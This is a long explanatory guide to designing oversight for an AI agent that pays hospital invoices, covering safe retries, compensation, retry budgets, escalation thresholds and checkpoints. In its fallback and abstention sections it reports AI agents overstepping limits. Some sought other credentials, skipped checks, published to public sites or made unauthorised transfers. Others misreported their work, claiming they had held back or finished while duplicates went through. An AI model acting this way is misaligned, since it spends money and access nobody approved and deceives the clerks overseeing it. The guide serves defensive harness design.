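|---|---|---|
| Send again with a new key, relying on the old permission | 30 | 12 cases with duplicate refunds |
| Confirm the permission, then send again with a new key | 36 | 6 cases with duplicate refunds |
| Send again with the original key | 31 | 9 cases with duplicates where the service ignored or had forgotten the key; 6 resent without current permission (some cases had both faults) |
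| Look up the earlier request and never send again | 42 | Nothing, but 6 cases stayed open |

Before repeating a payment, the harness needs to establish whether the hospital still authorises the payment, whether the earlier request could still go through, and whether there is reliable evidence of that request's result. A saved state, a current permission or a stable key can't answer all three questions by itself.

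The lookup policy got a perfect score, but it never sends a second request, so a payment lost in transit would stay open until a clerk dealt with it. Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the policies, the simulated service and the grading program themselves, and used no language model. Their treatment of open cases is still a good model for the hospital. The harness records the outcome as unknown and keeps the amount reserved, as it already does for the cumulative limit.

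Restoring a saved state can also make the agent repeat actions it has already taken. Suppose a clerk finds at eleven o'clock that the agent misread a batch of invoices, and restores its state from ten. The agent loses its record of the payments it made in between, but the suppliers still have the money. If the agent works through the batch again, it pays them twice. The log of payments and keys must therefore be stored outside the restorable state, and the harness must check it before every payment.

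### Undoing what has already happened

A rollback restores an earlier state. It works for a draft, a file under version control, or a database change that the hospital has not yet made final. It rarely works outside the hospital's own systems, so the alternative there is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one.

The standard scheme comes from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were trying to stop long tasks from locking data that shorter tasks needed. They split a long task into a sequence of small transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and gave each one except the last a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. The system then guarantees that it will carry out either the whole task,

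T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or a part of it followed by the compensations in reverse order,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Paying an invoice can be a saga:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the amount in the department's budget | Release the amount |
| 2 | Mark the invoice as ready to pay | Mark it as open |
| 3 | Pay the supplier | Ask for the money back |
| 4 | Email the supplier a payment notice | Send a correction |

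If the bank rejects the payment because the supplier has closed its account, the harness marks the invoice as open and then releases the budget. If the payment succeeds but the email fails, the harness should keep trying to send the email instead of asking for the money back. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery. The step that is hardest to reverse should come as late as possible, after every check that could still stop the task.

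Compensation undoes the effect of one action rather than restoring the earlier state. Suppose the budget stood at 10,000 euros, the agent reserved 1,840, and a colleague then reserved 500 for something else. To compensate, the harness has to add 1,840 euros to the current 7,660, which gives 9,500. If it wrote back the original 10,000, it would erase the colleague's reservation. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point about airline seats, where cancelling a booking means subtracting one from the current count.

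A compensation can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative version, or having a person repair the problem while the task waits. They call manual repair inelegant but practical. An unfinished saga holds no locks, so the wait doesn't block other work. At the hospital, the unfinished invoice would go to a clerk with a list of the steps already completed and those reversed.

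Their programmers wrote every compensation in advance, whereas an agent can invent one on the spot, which is riskier. A request to return money is itself an action, so it needs its own grade, rule and key, or a timeout could lead to two refunds. A refund can also be an attacker's goal, and some of the malicious messages in Retinraj's experiment asked for one. The harness should offer the agent a short list of prepared compensations and send anything else to a clerk.

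Some effects, such as a sent email or a payment to a fraudster, have no real compensation. The hospital can ask a website to remove patient data, but that won't remove copies others have made. Even a successful refund doesn't undo everything, so Li's scoring counts every duplicate, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The supplier may have had to explain the extra payment to an auditor, and the hospital may have missed another payment before the refund arrived.

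Agents show little sign of taking extra care with irreversible actions. After an unclear outcome, Li's agents repeated an irreversible action, such as an email, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions, though the difference could be chance. The agents gave no warning afterwards, and in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, they reported the task as completed. A clerk who relies on the agent's report will miss most duplicates, so the hospital should compare its payments with the bank's statement every day.

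### Fallbacks that cause harm

When retries fail, the agent looks for another way to reach its goal and can end up doing something nobody authorised. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

Anthropic's log of incidents contains two similar examples. An agent that got a login error searched configuration files for other credentials. Another agent was deploying software when a preliminary check failed, and it tried again with an option that skipped the check. Both agents were still working on the user's task, but they treated a safeguard or a missing permission as another technical obstacle. Anthropic doesn't report how often such incidents happen.

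A fallback is therefore a new action, and permission for the original action does not cover it. The upload to the internal drive was harmless because of the report's destination, which the fallback changed. The harness should check every fallback against the same rules as any other tool call, and the hospital should decide in advance which fallbacks it accepts. If the bank's connection is down, the agent may prepare a draft for a clerk, or leave the invoice until the next morning if it isn't due. It may not use the hospital's credit card or an account at another bank, even if it finds the details in a file.

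The harness also needs fallbacks for its own checks. Rule 4 requires a clerk when a supplier's account has changed in the last 30 days. If the supplier register is offline, the harness can't check for changes, so it should hold the payment. Skipping the rule would let the payment through even though the account might have changed recently.

An agent needs particular restraint after a rule refuses an action, because it can often find a version that the rule does not cover, such as making the same payment in instalments. Claude Code returns the classifier's refusal to the model and instructs it to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. This instruction may help, but the hospital still needs its cumulative limit.

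### Knowing when to stop

An agent that keeps trying can waste money, overload a service or eventually find a gap in the rules. A retry budget sets a limit on attempts, time or both. The hospital might begin with these:

| Situation | Budget | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup fails temporarily | Five attempts in two minutes | Set the invoice aside and continue with others |
| A payment has no clear outcome | Three attempts with the same key within an hour | A clerk asks the bank |
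| A request is invalid | One corrected attempt | A clerk checks the invoice |
| A large share of all calls to the bank fail | No further retries for ten minutes | Pause all payments and alert a clerk |

The harness has to count retries, and it should count them by invoice rather than by exact request. Otherwise an agent could get a new set of retries by changing a word in the payment reference.

Refusals need a separate limit. Claude Code's auto mode falls back to manual approval by a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is present, the harness ends the run. This rule gives an agent some room to recover from a mistaken refusal but stops one that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result.

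The two limits catch different problems. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on its employees' tool calls. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur in about one in 16 million sequences of three calls. In practice, an agent that rewords the same request may get the same mistaken answer three times, so reaching the limit can also point to a badly written rule, and a person should review the case either way.

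Whether a limit of 20 total refusals is suitable depends on the length of the session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach that limit through false alarms alone after about 5,000 calls. The hospital's agent makes 10,000 calls a day, so if the classifier reviewed every call, a day-long session would probably stop around noon even if nothing was wrong. The hospital should keep the limit of three refusals in a row for each invoice and replace the fixed total with a rate, such as an alert when refusals in any hour reach three times their usual number.

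## Deciding when the agent should escalate

With retry budgets and refusal limits, the harness calls a person after it has counted enough failures. Knowing when to call one is harder if nothing has failed. Suppose a supplier bills the hospital 900 euros for 40 boxes of sutures, and the order is for the "same quantity as last time". The supplier, order number and unit price all match, so rule 5 allows the payment. The agent has read the earlier order, which was for 20 boxes, so it needs to notice the difference and ask a person.

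A rule can force the agent to escalate whatever it concludes. Rule 3 does this for a payment of 2,500 euros, and a scheduled check does it in a long task. The agent can also choose to escalate when it judges that it may be wrong or lacks information. Forced escalation fails if nobody wrote the necessary rule, but the hospital can find missing rules by running examples through the harness. When escalation is left to the agent, it may overlook a problem, or see it and carry on, and the hospital can only measure how often that happens.

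The agent should be able to request a review based on its own judgment, but never to cancel one. If high confidence could override rule 4, a forged letter that convinced the agent would not reach the clerk who might have caught it.

### A threshold from two costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the point at which an agent should hand over a decision. Let *p* now be the probability that the proposed action is right, *c* the cost of a review and *D* the damage from an error. Escalating costs *c*. Acting costs nothing if the action is right and *D* if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*D*. Acting is cheaper only if

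*p* > 1 − *c*/*D*.

If a review costs 5 euros and an error costs 500 euros, the agent should act without review only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. This applies the earlier break-even rate of 1 error in 100 to a single payment instead of a whole class of payments.

Deciding payment by payment whether to review can save a lot of money. Suppose 20 of the day's 400 payments are doubtful and 10% of those are wrong, compared with 0.1% of the other 380. Reviewing all 400 would cost 2,000 euros but prevent only about 1,190 euros of damage. If the agent can identify the doubtful 20, reviewing only those would cost 100 euros and prevent 1,000 euros of damage.

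The threshold also depends on what an error would cost:

| Damage from an error | Act only above |
|---|---|
| 5 euros or less | Any probability |
| 50 euros | 90% |
| 500 euros | 99% |
| 10,000 euros | 99.95% |

The cost of a review includes the cost of waiting. If a payment is due tonight and no clerk is on duty until morning, a 40-euro late fee raises *c* to 45 euros and lowers the threshold for a 500-euro error to 91%.

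### What overconfidence costs

The formula works only if the agent's estimate of *p* is calibrated, which means that about 95% of the actions it rates as 95% likely to be right are right. An agent that is overconfident by five points might report 99% when the true figure is 94%, and so act without asking for a review. The expected loss is then 0.06 × 500 = 30 euros, while the review would have cost 5.

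DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias moves the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. At the hospital, an agent that is underconfident by five points never reaches 99%, so it sends every payment to a clerk. That wastes at most 5 euros per payment, while an overconfident agent can waste 25 euros on a single payment. But underconfidence would also bring back the 400 daily reviews that grading actions was meant to avoid.

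A large bias is fairly easy to detect. If a clerk checks 100 payments that the agent rated at 99%, a calibrated agent will have made about one error and the overconfident one about six. Distinguishing 99% accuracy from 98% takes many hundreds of checked payments, so the hospital shouldn't rely on a one-point difference until it has checked that many.

### When the reviewer misses errors

So far the reviewer has caught every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *r* of them, a review prevents just *r*(1 − *p*)*D* of expected damage, and the agent should act if

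*p* > 1 − *c*/(*rD*).

| Reviewer's catch rate | Act only above | Saved by escalating a payment that is 94% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 25 euros |
| 50% | 98% | 10 euros |
| 20% | 95% | 1 euro |
| 10% | 90% | Nothing; escalating loses 2 euros |

Poor review makes escalation worth less because the hospital pays the same 5 euros but avoids only a share *r* of the damage. When *r* is 1%, the threshold falls to zero, and the agent should never escalate a 500-euro decision.

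When its reviewer is careless, the agent should act on more doubtful payments under this formula. But the formula compares only acting and escalating, and both are worse than they would be with a good reviewer. The hospital could instead improve the review, or leave the most doubtful invoices unpaid until someone has time to investigate them. The hospital also has to measure *r*, since with a threshold set for a perfect reviewer, the agent will send clerks requests that aren't worth their time, and more requests may make them less careful.

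### The thresholds models actually use

A language model has no explicit setting for this threshold, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred one from behaviour. They asked eight models to predict decisions that people had already made, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model then saw its prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

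Each scenario included a hint about how reliable the prediction would be. In a loan scenario, for example, the hint might be that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hints and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They defined the implicit threshold as the accuracy at which a straight line through these points reached an escalation rate of 50%.

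The last column below shows what a review would have to cost for that threshold to be right when an error costs 500 euros.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching review cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 235 euros |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 220 euros |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 95 euros |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 75 euros |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 45 euros |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 40 euros |
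| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic prompt didn't include costs, but no model in the table is close to the 99% the hospital needs. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model had a much lower threshold than its smaller counterpart.

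To estimate calibration, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints. If a model then escalated as often as it had with an 85% hint, they took 85% to be its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that removing the hint doesn't change the model's threshold for escalating, which may not be quite true.

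Averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% and was right 78% of the time, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loans and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. Similarly, a hospital that checks calibration across all payments could miss an agent that is underconfident on routine orders and overconfident on handwritten ones.

### Prompts, reasoning and training

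The obvious remedy is to tell the model what errors cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence explaining that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They then counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
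| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason before answering. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall. Similarly, the earlier *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they could not answer.

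Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on films, which were not in its training data.

Without the hint, the score on hotel and loan cases fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy, usually 75% to 85%. With a cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most, it was right in only 48% to 68% of cases. Fine-tuning had taught the model how to use the formula, but not how to estimate its own reliability.

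So the hospital's harness can do the arithmetic, and the model doesn't need to learn it. The difficult part is finding *p*. The study also tested cost ratios only up to 50, half the hospital's, and only yes-or-no predictions with a known answer.

### Noticing that information is missing

An agent can't estimate its chance of being right about a question it hasn't noticed. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They started with tasks that leading models could usually solve and had experts create three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in total. Some gaps were missing facts, as in a request to count "quick" pit stops in motor races without a definition of "quick". Others were ambiguous or contradictory instructions.

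The agent could question a simulated colleague, a separate language model with a list of the gaps and their answers. The colleague supplied the answer if a question targeted a gap and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. Most gaps became visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of those in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request.

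Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision, *P*, is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall, *R*, is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. The score is

Ask-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 4/50 = 8%, and its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8/0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that finds the same four gaps with five questions scores 80%. The measure therefore penalises an agent that asks about everything.

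However, the score ignores what questions and errors cost. An agent that asks only two questions, both relevant, and leaves three gaps open would score 57%. If each question costs the hospital 5 euros and each open gap leads to a 500-euro error, this agent costs 1,510 euros, while the one that asked 50 questions costs 750 euros despite its much lower score. The hospital should therefore look at recall and precision separately and weigh them by its own costs.

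In the original test, pass rates fell sharply when the models had to decide for themselves whether to ask. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
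| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

Asking only some of the right questions wasn't enough, because a task was almost impossible to pass if any gap remained. The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task and usually built on a wrong assumption. Gemini asked nearly seven, but only about a third were relevant. Claude sometimes recognised a problem but didn't act on it. In 8 of its 20 database failures that involved a wrong goal or invented information, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway instead of asking.

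These scores are from April 2026 and are now badly out of date. In early December, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, Grok 4.7 at 76.0 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3, compared with 9.7 for GPT-5.4. The leaderboard doesn't label its scores, but they appear to be pass rates. Some older models score higher there than in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has 38 on the leaderboard and 24 in the paper for both kinds of task combined. Changes in the testing may therefore explain part of the rise, but not the wide gap between old and new models on the same list.

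Even the leading model fails many of the benchmark's tasks. If 79.7% is the share of tasks that it passes within three attempts, then a single attempt succeeds between 41% and 80% of the time. The hospital's agent gets only one attempt at a payment. Most invoices are much easier than these tasks, which have deliberate gaps, but invoices that require the agent to ask a question may not be.

### Teaching an agent to ask

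Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions by rewarding it during practice tasks. It gained 0.3 points for a question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

Training raised a model's Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and pass rates also rose, according to *HiL-Bench*, Scale AI's summary of its own benchmark (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Training on either kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other, which suggests that it had learned something general about recognising gaps. The evidence is limited to one model and 30 test tasks of each kind.

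These rewards also imply a threshold for asking a question. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, so a question is worth asking if its chance of finding a gap exceeds 0.1/(0.55 + 0.1), or about 15%. At the hospital, a 5-euro question is worth asking if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing a 500-euro error. A model trained with the published rewards might therefore ask too few questions for the hospital, which would need a smaller penalty for useless ones.

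Most organisations can change an agent's instructions more easily than its training. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tried this with several commercial coding harnesses. Better instructions and a separate tool for asking questions raised the pass rate of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 7% to 53%. The best result for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 was 15%, up from 3%.

Codex improved most when the instructions said it had to ask and would otherwise fail, while Claude Code improved more when the instructions no longer let it skip a question because the existing code seemed to imply an answer. Some wording that helped one harness made another worse. The hospital should test its instructions with the model and harness it uses, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

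### Agents that object too late

Asking a question helps only if the agent waits for the answer before acting. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and banking. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. At the hospital, both tasks might be to pay an invoice after checking the delivery record, but in one of them the record shows no delivery.

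The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have stopped.

Two models with the same overall score can carry quite different risks. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and correctly held back in 65.4% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7's rates were 76.5% and 79.0%. If the hospital weighted an error a hundred times as heavily as a review, it would prefer Claude's profile.

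Accuracy depended more on the kind of problem than on when it appeared. Average paired accuracy was 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% when two sources of information contradicted each other, which happens often with invoices. The models were also no more careful on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only required a report, so the harness shouldn't be designed on the assumption that an agent will be more careful before a payment.

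In the tasks that called for restraint, the runs ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs | What it would mean at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Held back and explained why | 59.9% | A clerk can resolve the problem |
| Held back without a clear explanation | 17.8% | The invoice may stay unpaid unnoticed |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% | The error goes through |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% | The error goes through, and the agent's report conceals it |

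The last outcome is rare but dangerous. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 sent unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a required check was unavailable. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking were contradictory. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool result had already shown the agent the problem, so more information would not have prevented them. The hospital's harness should therefore hold a payment until every open question about it has been answered. To enforce this, the harness can have the agent record doubts in a structured field, such as "delivery confirmed: no", and release the payment only after someone clears the field.

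The newest models in the test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. HiL-Bench scores have risen a lot since then, so newer models would probably do better here too, but agents that ask good questions more often may still act first and object afterwards. The test is also limited because language models generated its tasks and helped grade them, and each model attempted each task only once. However, three people who checked a sample of 100 pairs judged 94% to 98% of them well designed.

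An agent can also stop too late even when it does no damage. In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang distinguish agents that stop as soon as a task is clearly impossible from those that make unnecessary tool calls before stopping and those that never stop. A delayed question costs the hospital little money, but the clerk who could have answered it may have gone home.

### Estimating confidence from evidence

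Since models judge their own reliability poorly, the hospital should estimate *p* from another source where it can, most simply its own records. If 6 of the last 200 invoices with handwritten corrections led to errors, *p* is about 97% for the next one. The expected loss of 15 euros is more than the 5 euros a review costs, so these invoices should go to a clerk however confident the agent is. Once the pattern is clear, the hospital can write a rule that forces the escalation instead of leaving the choice to the agent.

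The agent can also match the same invoice several times and escalate if the answers disagree. This can expose a guess, but it will miss a mistake that the model makes in every run, such as accepting a forged letter.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proposes updating an estimate of the agent's chance of success at each step, using measurable signals such as how evenly the agent spreads its probability over possible next words. No signal is a reliable measure of confidence by itself, because a model can be certain and wrong. Shaikh uses past runs with known results to learn how often each signal appears in successes and in failures.

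Let *p*₀ be the agent's usual success rate, and let *f*₁(*e*) and *f*₀(*e*) be the probabilities of seeing signal *e* in a successful and a failed run. After signals *e*₁ to *e*ₜ, the new estimate *p*ₜ satisfies

*p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ) = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × *f*₁(*e*₁)/*f*₀(*e*₁) × … × *f*₁(*e*ₜ)/*f*₀(*e*ₜ).

If the hospital's agent matches 99.5% of invoices correctly, the odds of a correct match are 199 to 1. Suppose the agent hesitates between two supplier numbers, and such hesitation is ten times as common in wrong matches as in right ones. The odds fall to 19.9 to 1 and the estimated probability to 95.2%. This is below the threshold, so the harness calls a clerk. The formula treats the signals as independent, so if two signals usually appear together, it counts nearly the same evidence twice.

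In Shaikh's system, the agent hands the task to a stronger model that does it again. If that model is right with probability *q*, and the first agent has finished its work, handing over is worthwhile only if

*p* < *q* − *c*/*D*.

The same formula applies to a clerk who works out a payment from scratch instead of checking the agent's proposal. If the clerk is right 98% of the time, the threshold for acting falls to 97%. When the agent is more than 98% likely to be right, handing over makes an error more likely, so it isn't worth doing even if the clerk's time is free.

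The agent also has to decide whether to escalate now or gather more evidence. In a simulation, a rule that considered the value of further evidence escalated 40% of tasks and ended with 96.0% correct, compared with 68% escalated and 93.4% correct for a rule that ignored it. Shaikh warns against reading much into the exact accuracy figures, because the simulated stronger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

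Shaikh's main conclusion is that improving the estimate matters more than refining the rule that uses it. At the cost threshold, the avoidable cost is at most *D* times the average error in the estimate of *p*. For the hospital, an average error of one percentage point could cost up to 5 euros per decision, as much as a review. In another simulation, 30% of the tasks that the agent would fail showed the signals of success. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent handed over fewer tasks because it seemed to be doing well.

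A fraudster tries to create this situation. A good forgery makes the agent confident, so no measure of hesitation will reveal it, and the hospital still needs rule 4 and a phone call. The method also needs many examples of failure. If 1 payment in 100 is wrong, someone must find and label every wrong payment for the hospital to collect about 120 examples a month.

There is little evidence from real models. Shaikh tested a fixed threshold on small coding models, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model handing over to a 7-billion-parameter one, and confirmed two of three predictions. At equal cost, handing over partway through an answer worked better than waiting for the complete answer. The estimate also separated right answers from wrong ones better as the work went on. Nobody has yet shown that the method works when the agent hands over to a person.

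### Tiers borrowed from medicine

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges AI agents in three tiers, modeled on how a hospital nurse calls a physician about a difficult case and the physician calls a specialist. One model selects the medical roles a case needs, and another assigns them to tiers. Each agent that examines the case then gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasoning, and a recommendation on whether to escalate.

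A case can be escalated to the next tier if any agent recommends escalation or the tier agrees on it. The higher tier can accept the case or send it back with feedback. A final agent reads all the opinions and produces the assessment.

The system beat other single-model and multi-model setups on four of five medical safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it got 62.0% of medical triage cases right, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. Removing the lowest tier hurt the results most, and putting stronger models there improved them, probably because later tiers can't correct a case that the lowest tier never passes on. A hospital that screens invoices with its cheapest model and saves its best one for hard cases may therefore do better to swap them.

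The agents often asked for human review when their confidence was above 90%, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. This follows because the confidence needed to skip review rises with the damage an error would do, and 90% isn't nearly enough when an error would be disastrous. A harness that escalates only on low confidence would miss these cases, so it also needs to estimate the potential damage.

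Feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60% in an additional study. That is a large improvement, but two in five answers were still wrong even with expert help. The models are also old now, and benchmark triage questions are very different from triage in a working clinic.

The hospital could use a similar arrangement for invoices. When the agent flags an invoice as uncertain, a stronger model compares it with the order, the delivery record and the supplier's history, and passes it to a clerk only if it remains unclear. If the agent flags 40 invoices a day and the stronger model settles 30 of them, the hospital saves 150 euros in reviews. One wrongly approved payment costs 500 euros, so to save money overall, the stronger model must wrongly approve fewer than one in every 100 invoices it settles. It should not be able to cancel an escalation that a rule requires.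 Otherwise, whether a clerk reviews a new bank account would depend on two models, and both might accept the same forged letter.

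## Placing checkpoints in a long task

An agent escalates only when it has doubts. In a long task, it may make an early mistake without noticing and build on it for an hour. A checkpoint is a planned point where a person confirms the work so far, whether or not the agent has doubts. Each checkpoint takes someone's time, so the hospital has to decide how many it needs and where to put them.

Suppose the agent has to settle a year's account with a drug wholesaler:

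1. Collect the invoices and delivery records.
2. Find the price list that applies.
3. Compare each invoice with the price list.
4. Subtract credits and rebates.
5. Draft a payment for the balance.
6. Send the payment.

If the agent picks an expired price list in step 2, it can carry out steps 3 to 5 perfectly and still get the wrong balance. A clerk who confirms every step will catch the mistake at once, but will also read several results that are nearly always right. Checking only the draft payment means less reading, but if the draft is wrong, the clerk has to search the whole task for the cause and the agent has to redo most of it. Practice varies. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners reviewed an agent's changes step by step.

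Errors tend to carry forward. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs.

Early errors can also be the hardest to find afterwards. *TrajAudit* (2026), a program that diagnoses failed coding runs, found the decisive error in 54% to 57% of cases when the error came near the middle of the run, but in only 19% to 26% when it came in the first fifth. A flawed early plan leaves no visible point where good work turns bad, so the program often identified a later step as the cause.

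### The cheapest schedule

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) used a calculation to decide where to place checkpoints. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip or copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, most people checked whether the result was right, then went through the steps from the beginning to diagnose the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work.

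Let *a* be the time to confirm a result, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, *f* the time to explain a correction, and *r* the time the agent takes to redo one step. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. With equal costs for every step, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *a* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*ₘ × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

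where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *P* is the probability that all these steps are right, *F*ₘ the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one, and *V*(*k*) the lowest expected time still to come once the user has verified step *k*. The formula omits the first run of each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

The program finds the cheapest schedule by working backwards. After the second-to-last step, the only option is to check at the end, which gives one value of *V*. One step earlier, there are two options, and the program keeps the cheaper one. It continues this way to the start of the task.

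A task with two steps is short enough to do by hand. Set *a*, *d* and *r* to 1 and leave out *f*, as Zhou and colleagues do when they solve the model, because every error needs a correction whenever the user finds it. Each step has a 90% chance of being right. Once the user has verified step 1, the expected remaining time *E* is one confirmation plus a 10% chance of inspecting step 2, redoing it and being back in the same position:

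*E* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *E*), so *E* = 1.2/0.9 = 1.33.

If the user checks only at the end, there is a 10% chance that step 1 is wrong, which means inspecting one step and redoing two. There is a 9% chance that step 2 is the first wrong one, which means inspecting two and redoing one:

*T*(end only) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *T*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + *E*), so *T* = 1.69/0.9 = 1.88.

If the user checks both steps,

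*T*(both) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *T*) + 0.9 × *E*, so *T* = 2.4/0.9 = 2.67.

| Chance that each step is right | Check only at the end | Check both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8 |

The extra check saves slightly more work than it adds if the agent is wrong half the time, but not if the agent is reliable. The two schedules take the same amount of work when *p*² + *p* = 1, which is a success rate of about 62% per step. These figures assume that the user keeps to one schedule after an error. Allowing a switch lowers the higher figure in each row, to 2.59 and 8.25, but the same schedule still takes less work.

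The wholesaler's account is less uniform. Suppose the agent finds the right price list 80% of the time and gets each of the other steps right 99% of the time. Confirming takes a clerk two minutes, inspecting a step takes one, and redoing a step takes the agent five. For the five steps before the payment goes out, the same recurrence gives:

| Checkpoints | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 12.3 minutes |
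| After step 5 only | 8.7 minutes |
| After steps 2 and 5 | 6.8 minutes |

No other schedule takes less time than the last one, which puts the extra check directly after the unreliable step. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues also found that checkpoints clustered around unreliable steps. When all steps were equally reliable, the best schedule checked almost every step if their reliability was 70% or below, but checked only at the end if it was 99%. Fewer checkpoints are needed when confirmations take longer, or when diagnosing errors and redoing steps takes less time.

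They also compared their schedules with schedules that placed checkpoints at random. The best random schedules had about the same number of checkpoints and were only slightly slower. So when steps are equally reliable, choosing roughly the right number of checkpoints matters more than choosing exactly where to put them.
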